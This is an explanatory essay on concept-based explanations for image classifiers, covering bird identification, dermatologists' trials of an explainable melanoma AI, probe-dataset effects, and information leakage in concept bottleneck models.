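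The complaint about generic concepts reflects what birders need from a field mark, which is a visible feature that helps separate a species from others it might be mistaken for. A "white body" is little help because many birds have one. The supercilium, a stripe above the eye, separates the Marsh Wren from the House Wren, and a wingbar, a stripe across the folded wing, can separate other pairs. The supercilium doesn't help separate the Marsh Wren from another species that has one, so a mark's usefulness depends on which species the birder is comparing. Birders also use song and location, and some of Merlin's users wondered why the explanations for a photo left these out.

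Dermatologists have a comparable vocabulary for melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths. They examine a suspicious spot with dermoscopy, which magnifies and lights the skin, and try to distinguish melanoma from an ordinary mole, or nevus. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) lists ten criteria for melanoma and eight for nevi, compiled from established sources and dermatologists' comments. The melanoma criteria include thick branched lines, grey patterns and black dots near the edge. Some criteria apply only to certain parts of the body. On the palms and soles, for example, parallel lines on the ridges of the skin suggest melanoma, while those in the furrows suggest a nevus.

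The seven-point checklist, a scoring system for dermoscopy, assigns points to melanoma criteria. No single criterion is worth enough points to reach the usual threshold of three, so a doctor needs at least two criteria to diagnose melanoma.

Several of the criteria describe an arrangement rather than a separate part. Radial lines at the edge of a lesion count towards melanoma if they occupy only some of the edge, but towards a nevus if they go all the way round, so a model could detect the lines and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Another criterion, "only one pattern and only one colour", describes the lesion as a whole.

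Experts who use the same list often choose different criteria for the same lesion. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap with the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of criteria that two people share, divided by the number one person chose plus the number the other chose. If two doctors each choose two criteria and have one in common, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. Across more than 5,000 pairs of clinicians who had diagnosed the same image, the average was 0.28, and the median was close to zero. The average overlap between a clinician and the researchers' AI was 0.27.

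Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment between the AI and the clinicians. A more cautious reading is that the AI's reasons differ from a clinician's about as much as another clinician's do. An explanation that resembles one expert's reasoning will often look unfamiliar to another expert. Dermatologists even differ in their terminology, with some using metaphorical names for what they see and others using plain descriptions.

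### Recognising a bird or a lesion as a whole

A more basic objection to the argument from resemblance is that experts, with enough practice, seem to recognise many things at a glance, without going through their parts. Birders call the overall impression of a bird's shape, posture and movement its "jizz", and an experienced birder may recognise a wren by it before noticing the eyebrow stripe. If so, a list of parts would resemble how a beginner identifies a bird, or the reasons an expert gives when asked.

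Studies of eye movements offer some support for this. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dreiseitl and colleagues tracked the eyes of 16 people at three levels of dermoscopy training as they examined 28 images. The experts were faster and more accurate than the others. They also made fewer fixations (points where the eyes stop), which suggests that they were responding to a pattern more than searching for features.

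Chanda and colleagues found a similar link among dermatologists working with an AI. For the 23 in this analysis who wore a dedicated eye tracker, the correlation between years of experience and number of fixations was −0.78 when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and −0.61 when they also saw its explanation. A value of −1 would mean that more experience always went with fewer fixations. Less precise webcam recordings showed no reliable link.

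However, someone who checks individual parts and knows exactly where to find them would also need few fixations, so this does not prove that experts recognise the whole. Chanda and colleagues' own explanation is closer to this one, since they attribute their result to experts' speed in identifying the key features.

Defenders of part-based explanations can also accept that experts recognise a bird or a melanoma as a whole rather than by its parts, and reply that parts are still useful for teaching and justification. A mentor cannot convey an overall impression of a bird in words, but can tell a beginner to look for a white eyebrow. A doctor who wants to cut out a lesion may have to give a colleague reasons that the colleague can check.

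The AI in the 2024 melanoma study learned from justifications of this kind. Fourteen dermatologists received images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, chose the criteria that explained each diagnosis, and marked them on the image. Their labels record how dermatologists justify a diagnosis they already know, which may differ from how they reach one.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original argument. If experts do not recognise things through their parts, resemblance to expert recognition is no reason to use parts in explanations. The case for using them then depends on whether expert justifications help other people check an answer or learn a skill. Chanda and colleagues suggest another way to teach, which is to show trainees recordings of where experts look. This could teach them how to search without naming any features.

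### Melanoma diagnosis with and without explanations

The 2024 study tested whether explanations in dermatologists' own terms improve their diagnoses. The researchers' AI resembles a concept bottleneck model, but instead of a trained label predictor it uses a fixed rule that returns "melanoma" if the network finds at least two melanoma criteria. During training, the researchers rewarded the network for relying on the regions that the dermatologists had marked. On 200 test images, the AI's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on nevi) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained without the criteria.

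Using human criteria therefore did not reduce accuracy here. However, Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that an AI guided towards known criteria may not discover patterns that dermatologists have missed. One of Merlin's users had hoped to learn about such patterns.

The explanation names each criterion, outlines it on the image and describes the evidence for it as strong or weak. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists who advised them said a heatmap's colours hid the lesion. Naming each criterion makes a doctor less likely to misjudge which feature in the outlined area the AI used.

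The 116 participants who completed the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and a specialist nurse. They diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart, without being told that the images were the same. In the first round they worked alone and chose criteria to justify each diagnosis. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation.

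| | Alone | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, from 1 to 10 | – | about 7.5 | about 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis, from 1 to 10 | – | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis improved accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding the explanation improved it by less than one point, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Between the second and third rounds, 52 participants became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same.

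Confidence and trust rose reliably when participants saw the explanations. Chanda and colleagues report average increases of 12.25% in confidence and 17.52% in trust, but the average scores in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, or roughly 3.5%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage changes in individual ratings. A rise from 2 to 4 then counts as 100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%, so the average percentage change can be positive even when the average rating hardly changes.

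The study found little evidence that the added trust went to the right diagnoses. In the third round, participants trusted the AI equally whether its explanation offered strong or weak evidence, with average scores of 6.95 and 6.96. Their trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI, averaging 7.55 over the second and third rounds when they did and 4.8 when they did not. When the AI was wrong, participants agreed with it somewhat more often after seeing the explanation, though the difference was not statistically reliable. This result does not support the idea that familiar reasons make errors easier to spot.

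### Trust and shared reasons

Chanda and colleagues also tested the argument from resemblance more directly, by asking whether clinicians trusted the AI more when its reasons matched their own. For each image, they compared the criteria each clinician chose in the first round with those the AI gave in the third. They included only cases in which the clinician and the AI made the same diagnosis, because agreement about the diagnosis strongly affects trust.

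The correlation between overlap and trust was very weak (0.087). It was 0.23 when both had diagnosed melanoma and −0.10 when both had diagnosed a nevus. The researchers repeated the test with trust scores from the second round and found no reliable correlation, as one would expect given that nobody had seen the AI's reasons in that round.

For melanoma, clinicians tended to trust the AI more when they shared its reasons, but the link was modest. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranking of the trust scores. The correlation also doesn't show that the shared reasons caused the trust. An obvious melanoma is likely to show textbook criteria, which a clinician and the AI will both pick, and the clinician may trust the AI's diagnosis simply because the case is easy.

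The result for nevi has a more specific explanation. The AI's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen this reason for most of the nevi, and many participants disagreed with it. The term comes from the experts' list, but it doesn't describe anything in the image that a doctor could check. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the AI lost trust here because it made a mistake that people would not make. They cite research in which people judged a machine's advice more accurate when its errors resembled human ones. If so, resemblance to people can increase trust in a machine without making it more reliable.

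The order of the rounds is also a reason for caution, because every participant saw the explanations last, after two rounds with the same lesions and one with the AI, and watched an extra video on how to read them. Familiarity alone could have raised confidence and trust somewhat. The study also cannot separate the effect of the named criteria from that of the outlines or the statements about strong and weak evidence.

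### The eye-tracking study

The 2025 follow-up did find an improvement in accuracy. Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanation as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Over 16 images, a gain of 2.8 points is about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

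Most of the dermatologists took part online, with a webcam tracking their eyes, and their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Another 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but this difference was not statistically reliable in such a small group.

Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why this study found a reliable gain when the earlier one did not. Participants only had to make a diagnosis and did not rate their confidence or trust. The AI was more accurate, at 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data. The explanation showed only the criterion with the strongest evidence, while the earlier study's explanation could show several at once. Any of these changes might have helped, but the study did not test them separately.

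Here too, the dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round. Chanda and colleagues point to radiology studies which found that doctors rarely remember images they have seen before, so memory is probably not the main problem. But the dermatologists may have become used to working with the AI, or been more careful the second time. A control group that saw the AI's diagnosis without explanations in both rounds would have shown how much accuracy improves anyway.

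The two studies also differ on who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanation was added. One possible reason is that people need to know the criteria already to use them, which would make the explanations less useful to beginners. The follow-up found no link between experience and benefit, but it measured experience in years, whereas the earlier study asked how much clinicians used dermoscopy, so the two results are hard to compare.

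Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists examined the screen more closely when they disagreed with the AI. When they saw only the AI's diagnosis, they averaged 14.2 fixations per image if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they did not. When they also saw the explanation, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7, though this may only be because there was more on the screen to look at. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the rounds with and without the explanation. Eye tracking records only where people look, so it cannot show whether a dermatologist was checking the named criterion or was confused by it.

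In the 2024 version of the AI, the diagnosis followed from the predicted criteria. To improve accuracy, the researchers gave the new version a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly, and trained it partly on images without criteria labels. The criteria now appear alongside the diagnosis but need not have produced it. The dermatologists' improvement therefore does not show that an explanation has to reflect the AI's calculation to be useful.

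### Other studies with clinicians

Few other studies have tested concept-based explanations on doctors. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found about 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, only eight of which used written explanations based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers medical imaging more broadly and includes six studies in which clinicians evaluated concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants in six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality to be useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to heatmap-like ones.

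The review's most informative comparison is between three studies of prostate MRI. In the first, ten radiologists used explanations that highlight important regions. They reported low trust and no clinical benefit, mainly because the highlighted regions were inaccurate. In a companion study, such explanations did not help ten radiologists detect lesions. In the third study, seven radiologists used interactive concept-based explanations, with positive results for understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring lesions on a standard scale. This is one of the few signs that concepts may improve clinical performance as well as opinions of the AI. But the three studies had different designs, and the one on concepts was the smallest.

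*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared types of explanation within a single group of ten radiologists from eight British institutions, who used a simulated AI to help assess how far lung cancers had spread. They saw explanations based on important input features, explanations based on high-level concepts, and general information about how the system works. Each of the three made them more willing to adopt the AI than no explanation did, so at least some of the appeal of explanations did not depend on expert concepts.

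## Whether the concepts shown drive the prediction

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that a person finds it a convincing reason for that output. It can have either quality without the other. For the classifier that recognises House Wrens by garden fences, "brown back, short tail" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. "Fence" would seem absurd to a birder, but it would be faithful and would help the birder more in deciding whether to believe the label.

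The preferences of Merlin's users and the dermatologists' trust ratings are evidence about plausibility. They provide little evidence about faithfulness, which a person cannot judge from the explanation alone. To test faithfulness, a researcher usually has to change something and see what the model does. For a concept-based explanation, the researcher must test whether the concept's value depends on the named thing in the photo and whether the label depends on that value. In a CBM, a user can calculate the label from the concept values by hand, because the label predictor is usually a weighted sum. But the values themselves come from a large network that nobody can interpret directly. With a post-hoc explanation, both links are uncertain.

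### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how far a post-hoc explanation depends on the images used to produce it. They took one classifier, which sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, and explained it twice, using two different parts of Broden as the probe dataset. One part, ADE20k, has 19,733 images, and the other, Pascal, has 10,103. The classifier and the method, a fitted weighted sum of concepts, stayed the same. These are some of the concepts that received the largest weights:

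| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky | tire, sky, dog |
| Bedroom | bed, tapestry, lamp | bed, sofa, bedclothes |

Someone who saw only the ADE20k explanation for "hockey arena" would probably think the classifier worked sensibly, but someone who saw only the Pascal one might think it was broken. Such differences arise partly because the datasets' images show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so a regression on ADE20k has few examples for linking dogs with anything.

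The same thing happened with explanations of single neurons, the units of a network. *Network Dissection*, the paper that introduced Broden, names a neuron after the concept that best matches the places in the images where the neuron is most active. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 neurons with each dataset, and 60 of them received very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, but that probably doesn't explain most of these differences, because the neurons' scores for the other dataset's concept were usually below 0.04, the method's cutoff for a strong response.

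The concept activation vectors used in TCAV also differed between the two datasets. For 32 concepts reasonably common in both, the cosine between the ADE20k vector and the Pascal vector averaged about 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. In 500 dimensions, two directions chosen at random usually have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09. Yet the vectors recognised their concepts well, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about nine times out of ten.

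These two findings are compatible, because many boundaries can separate the same two sets of pictures. The low cosine therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks a consistent way to represent a ceiling. It is still a problem for TCAV, because using a different vector may change the analyst's answer about whether ceilings matter.

The Pascal explanation may still be an accurate summary of the classifier's behavior on Pascal. If few Pascal images look like a hockey arena, "plaything" and "road" may be the labels that best track the classifier's output on that dataset. But the summary shouldn't be read as a description of how the classifier works everywhere. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, though they admit there are few to choose from. They tested the three methods on only one scene classifier, so the size of the effect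 for other classifiers is unknown.

### First the bed, then the bedroom

An explanation such as "bedroom, because there is a bed" suggests that the network first detects the bed and then uses it to recognise the room. If so, detecting beds should be at least as easy for a network as recognising bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a standard image network, then comparing how well the classifiers detected the concepts with how well networks recognise the classes.

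They used normalised average precision. To calculate average precision, one sorts the images by the classifier's confidence that the concept is present, from highest to lowest. For each image that shows the concept, one works out what share of the images so far show it. The average of these shares is the score, and a perfect ranking scores 100%. Common concepts score higher than rare ones even when the classifier ranks them no better, so the normalised version treats every concept as if it were as rare as a class, which for CUB means one photo in 200.

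For CUB, the median score was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. For the scene classifier, the medians were 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The researchers also compared ten scenes with the concepts that mattered most in individual explanations, and each scene had at least one top concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its top concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

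If a network recognises bathrooms well but bathtubs badly, it probably doesn't use "bathtub" to predict "bathroom". It may respond to the room's layout or tiles instead, and the explanation may list the bathtub only because bathtubs are usually found in bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, though easily learned concepts don't guarantee that it is correct.

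The figures cast doubt on the order of events but don't refute it. The 2.3% figure sounds worse than it is. Suppose that a fifth of the photos show a black wing, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly reports a black wing in 5% of the rest. When this detector reports a black wing, it is right 82% of the time. If only one photo in 200 showed a black wing, the same detector would be right only about a tenth of the time. The normalisation makes the comparison with species fairer, but the resulting score doesn't describe how often the detector errs on real photos. CUB's unreliable concept labels would also lower even a perfect detector's score.

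A class can also be easier to recognise than any of its parts, because weak clues add up. Suppose one scene in 365 is a bathroom, and a faint hint of a bathtub multiplies the odds of "bathroom" by four. That hint alone raises the probability to only about 1%. Five independent hints of the same strength multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which raises the probability to about 74%. A network that combines hints this way does use bathtubs, even though it can't reliably detect one.

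Finally, the concept scores come from a network that was not trained on these concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* showed on CUB that concept training makes a large difference, so the 2.3% is stronger evidence against post-hoc explanations than against CBMs. A CBM also avoids the problem because its label predictor receives only the concept values, although those values may not mean what their names suggest.

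### How "striped chest" can encode the species

Leakage is information about the label that concept values carry beyond the meaning of the concept names. It can happen even when no concept is wrong. In the following example, with invented numbers, two sparrow species both have striped chests and differ only in leg colour. The model's only concept is "striped chest".

During training, the encoder learns to give the stripes a value of 0.95 in photos of species A and 0.75 in photos of species B. Both values count as "present", so the concept is correct in every photo. The label predictor calculates a score for species A as 20 × value − 17:

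| | Value for "striped chest" | Score for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of species A | 0.95 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Photo of species B | 0.75 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Either photo, after the user confirms the stripes | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

The model names every bird correctly, and its explanation is always "striped chest: present". A user would take the difference between scores of 0.95 and 0.75 for a difference in certainty, but it encodes leg colour. This becomes visible only if the user confirms the stripes on a bird of species B, because the label then changes from the correct species to the wrong one, even though the user is right about the stripes.

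*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the CBM training objective, which rewards each unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire photo and still satisfy the objective.

### Measuring leakage

Two research groups have proposed measures based on mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much the predicted concept ĉ reveals about the label y with how much the true concept c reveals:

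leakage = I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before one knows anything else. Negative results count as zero. The sparrow example has equal numbers of each species, so H(y) is one bit. The true concept gives no information about the species, since both have stripes, but the predicted value identifies it. The leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much more information the predicted concepts give about one another than the true concepts do.

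The most striking evidence in the paper comes from pairs of models that look equally good by the usual measures. For each model, Parisini and colleagues replaced all the concept values with the true ones. They then calculated how far the label accuracy fell short of what a predictor trained on true concepts would achieve. Two of the pairs, both trained on artificial data, show how large the difference can be:

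| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of numbers, concepts passed on as probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Tables of numbers, concepts passed on as raw scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| 3D shapes, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D shapes, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last model predicted every concept and label correctly, but it lost most of its accuracy when given perfect concept values. Its label predictor must have relied on something in the predicted values other than the concepts. High concept accuracy is therefore no evidence that the label follows from the concepts.

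The leakage scores tended to be higher where the shortfall was larger. For the label score, the correlation was 0.72 on CUB and 0.49 on images of skin lesions. A model that responds badly to true concepts must be leaking, but a small shortfall doesn't rule out leakage.

Parisini and colleagues also tested what causes leakage. Training with a low λ, which gives the concepts little weight, increased leakage, while raising λ reduced it but never to zero. Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the label predictor was a weighted sum but the true rule was not. The last result is a problem for CBM developers, who usually choose a weighted sum because people can read it. If the predictor is too simple for the task, the encoder can end up handling the missing complexity, and people can't see how it does so.

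Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate a similar quantity more directly. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. If adding the predicted concepts improves the prediction, they must contain information about the label that the true ones lack. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate usually rose and fell as it should. But it depended on the type of classifier, and in some runs it was negative, which is impossible for a real quantity of information. Researchers can use such a measure to compare models, but it isn't yet precise enough to certify one.

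### Closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to pass on only "present" or "absent". In the sparrow example, 0.95 and 0.75 would both become 1, which would remove the code. Parisini and colleagues treat models of this type as free of leakage, provided that the label predictor learns from the true concepts and never from the encoder's outputs. This condition matters because Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage even with yes-or-no values. For example, if the encoder regularly misses the stripes on one species, a predictor that learns from the encoder's outputs could use "absent" as a sign of that species.

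Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous values but penalise the extra information. They add a component that predicts each unit's value from the concept label alone, and they train the model to keep the unit close to that prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Every photo of a striped chest should then produce about the same value, whatever the species. This also gives corrections a clear meaning, since a user who switches the concept on sets the unit to 3. The original CBMs had to use a percentile of past scores instead.

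Under both remedies, the two sparrows get the same value for "striped chest", so the model can't tell them apart and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. One could add leg colour to the list of concepts, but only if someone knows it is missing and can label it.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from this loss of accuracy. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model limited to an incomplete list makes mistakes it could otherwise avoid. Using language models to write the lists doesn't solve this, since CBMs built on those lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites surveys in which people put accuracy before interpretability, and doubts that anyone will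 use a CBM that loses much accuracy.

He proposes controlling the leak instead of closing it. In the sparrow example, the model could keep "striped chest" at 1 for both species and store the leg colour in a separate, unnamed number, which is 1 for species A and 0 for species B. With a score of 4 × unnamed number − 2, the model would give the same probabilities as before, 0.88 and 0.12. Confirming the stripes would no longer change the label, because the unnamed number would encode the species.

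Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The unnamed part must contain the information about the label that the concepts lack, and all the information a concept gives about the label must be in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept. He encourages both by adding a training penalty for mistakes the model makes in predicting the label when all its concept values are replaced by the true ones. He proves that minimising this penalty achieves the first condition under certain assumptions. For the second, he only hypothesises that training favours simple solutions and that the simplest is to use the corrected values directly instead of storing the same information again elsewhere.

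He tested this on CUB using only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concepts. The comparison model was a CBM with independent training, which leaks very little.

| | Leaky model with the penalty | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (ROC AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. Large models of this type barely responded to corrections when trained without the penalty, so the benefit comes from the training method and not from leakage itself. In another test, an ordinary network was trained with the penalty but without concept labels to match. The 22 neurons that the training procedure had overwritten with true concept values still came to track those concepts,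 with an average ROC AUC of 81%.

To address the possible objection that the leaky model no longer bases its predictions on the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the independent CBM. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without the penalty shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM. He asks why anyone who considers the independent CBM interpretable should deny that the leaky model trained with the penalty is too.

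This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always ruins a CBM, but it doesn't settle whether the explanation is faithful. The overlap covers only the largest weights, and 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed numbers matter a great deal. The leaky model correctly identified at least a quarter of the birds that the independent CBM got wrong or could not separate, and for those birds the 22 concepts were evidently not enough.

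Espinosa Zarlenga answers that an incomplete list limits every model's explanations, even without leakage. That seems to confuse explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's label. The independent CBM's concepts don't fully explain why the bird belongs to its species, but they do account for the label the model gave. A user who disagrees with the label can follow the sum and find the reason. With the leaky model, the same user may check all 22 concepts, find them correct and still not know why the label is wrong. An interface could reduce this problem by showing how many points came from unnamed numbers.

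Parisini and colleagues recommend the opposite. They advise developers to train several predictors on the true concepts before building a concept-based model. If even the most flexible predictor is inaccurate and nobody can supply more concepts, they advise against using a concept-based model for the task. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover, so the model may encode signs of spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

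The penalty is meant to prevent this, so the two positions are closer than they look. They differ mostly in purpose. Someone who wants accurate labels and a way to make corrections has good reason to accept controlled leakage, but someone who has to approve each decision needs to know what it rests on, and 26 points of accuracy from unnamed sources may be a reason for alarm. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the safety objections that leakage can make corrections fail on photos unlike the training data and can help a model exploit accidental patterns, though he regards the second as a problem of neural networks in general.

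*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts well-controlled leakage about the label when the concepts are insufficient, but calls leakage between concepts "always undesirable". The second claim is open to dispute because, as Parisini and colleagues note, a model can recover from a badly predicted concept when the concepts carry information about one another. But this redundancy also makes it hard to know what a concept value is based on.

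### Concepts read from the wrong place

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher examined how a photo affects the predicted concepts. They trained a concept encoder on CUB and edited the bill out of a bird photo. The encoder still predicted concepts about the bill, including its length and shape, with high confidence. For two of the three bill concepts shown, it did so even after they removed the whole head.

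The likely reason is that the concepts are correlated. In CUB, birds with a yellow belly usually have a yellow breast, and a bird's general shape is a good predictor of its bill. An encoder can therefore use one concept to predict another and still do well on test photos, where the same correlations hold. CUB's species-level labels also reward this, because each bird is labeled with the usual bill for its species, whether or not the photo shows it.

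The edited photo is only suggestive evidence, because a headless bird is unlike anything in the training data. Heidemann and colleagues therefore also used unedited photos. For each pair of concepts, they compared accuracy on photos that show both concepts or neither with accuracy on photos that show only one. If the encoder judged each concept separately, accuracy should be similar in the two groups. For strongly correlated concepts in CUB, it was clearly lower on photos that show only one.

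They then created pictures of simple 3D shapes so that they could set the correlations themselves. In one dataset, a torus (a ring shape) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together. On pictures where the two appeared independently, the encoder was right about the torus 99.5% of the time but about the icosphere only 43.1% of the time. It had apparently learned to detect the torus and used that to predict both concepts. With plenty of training data, this happened only at correlations of about 0.9 or higher, but with less data it also happened at lower ones. Training a separate model for each concept and giving more weight to pictures with only one of the two shapes helped in early tests.

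On German traffic signs, the concepts "number 1" and "number 2" often occur together. Erasing the 1 barely changed the prediction for either concept, while erasing the 2 changed both. An explanation that listed "number 1" as present would have been true of the sign, but the encoder based that prediction on the 2.

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue give an example in which both links appear to fail. They masked the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts refer to, and the scores for some of those concepts went up. Two of the four concepts shown became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly. If the prediction had depended only on the concepts as named, one would expect those errors to put it at risk. Leakage is a possible but unproven explanation, because this is a single photo and a prediction can still be correct despite two errors among 112 concepts.

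Huang and colleagues also measured how the features behind each concept are organised inside the network, using a score that is high when each concept has its own coherent group of features. Three models with almost the same concept accuracy on CUB (90.6% to 91.5%) scored from 0.36 to 0.62. These figures come from one training run per model. The researchers point out that a high score doesn't mean the features respond to the right part of the bird.

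### Prototypes that match for reasons people can't see

A prototype-based explanation has no concept names that could be wrong, but showing a box around a wing beside a picture of another wing still suggests that the model matched them because they look alike. ProtoPNet compares them only as vectors. The HIVE study asked participants to judge how similar the matched patches were, and found that their judgements differed from the models' similarity scores. A person may see no resemblance between two patches of feather that the model scores as a close match.

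Users can see such a mismatch, but others may be hidden from them. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially crafted changes to a photo could mislead ProtoPNet's matching, and so could the traces that ordinary JPEG compression leaves in an image file. A person comparing two wings would look at colour and barring and would never think of file compression. The explanation is faithful in the sense that it correctly shows which stored patch the model matched, but it leaves out the property that made the patches similar, which a user would need to know to judge the match.

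The box can also mislead, because the network calculates each cell of its grid from an area of the photo that is usually much larger than the cell. A match that appears on the wing may therefore depend partly on the branch beside it.

### What a user can notice

Some of these failures are visible in the explanation. A user can see that a concept is wrong for the photo, that "black bill" is marked present on a bird whose bill is hidden, or that two matched patches look nothing alike. A user of the hockey-arena classifier would also notice that "plaything, road" doesn't fit. In each case, though, the user learns only that something is odd. The classifier might be responding to playthings, which would make the explanation faithful and the classifier bad, or the probe dataset might be unsuitable, in which case the explanation would not be evidence of a fault in the classifier.

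Users can also check a CBM without technical knowledge by confirming a concept that the model already has right and seeing whether the label changes. A large change, as with the two sparrows, suggests that the old value contained information beyond the concept. An unchanged label does not rule out leakage, because the label also stays the same in a model with controlled leakage.

The other failures are not visible in the explanation itself. If the bill is in the photo and the concept is correct, a user cannot tell that the encoder was using the body. Nor can a user tell from an explanation made with ADE20k that Pascal would have produced a different one. Finding such failures requires someone with access to the model to erase the bill, repeat the explanation with other images, or replace the concept values with true ones and measure how the labels change. A person who receives one plausible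 explanation for one photo cannot run these tests, and has less reason to ask for them the more natural the listed concepts are.

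## Finding a wrong output by checking its parts

A user can check whether each concept listed in a concept-based explanation is really there, though they usually can't test the model on edited photos. For example, an email filter might label a message "legitimate" and report that it puts no time pressure on the reader. A user who reads "your account closes tonight" in the message can see that the report is wrong and has a reason to distrust the label.

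The case for verifying outputs in this way combines four claims:

1. People can judge a concept more easily than the label.
2. Wrong labels come with wrong concepts.
3. Correcting the concepts corrects the label.
4. People will do the checking.

Checking concepts doesn't help if they are as hard to judge as the label. If wrong labels often come with correct concepts, a careful user will find no mistake and may accept the label more confidently than before. Checking six concepts also takes longer than copying one label. A user who finds a wrong concept can reject the label even if the model doesn't allow interventions.

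Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which laying out the model's reasoning doesn't do by itself. They attribute the frequent failure of explanations to improve decisions to the fact that most tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever form the explanation takes. A maze is an exception. Solving it is slow, but anyone can verify a path drawn on it by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A list of concepts is a weaker aid, because every concept on it can be right while the label is wrong.

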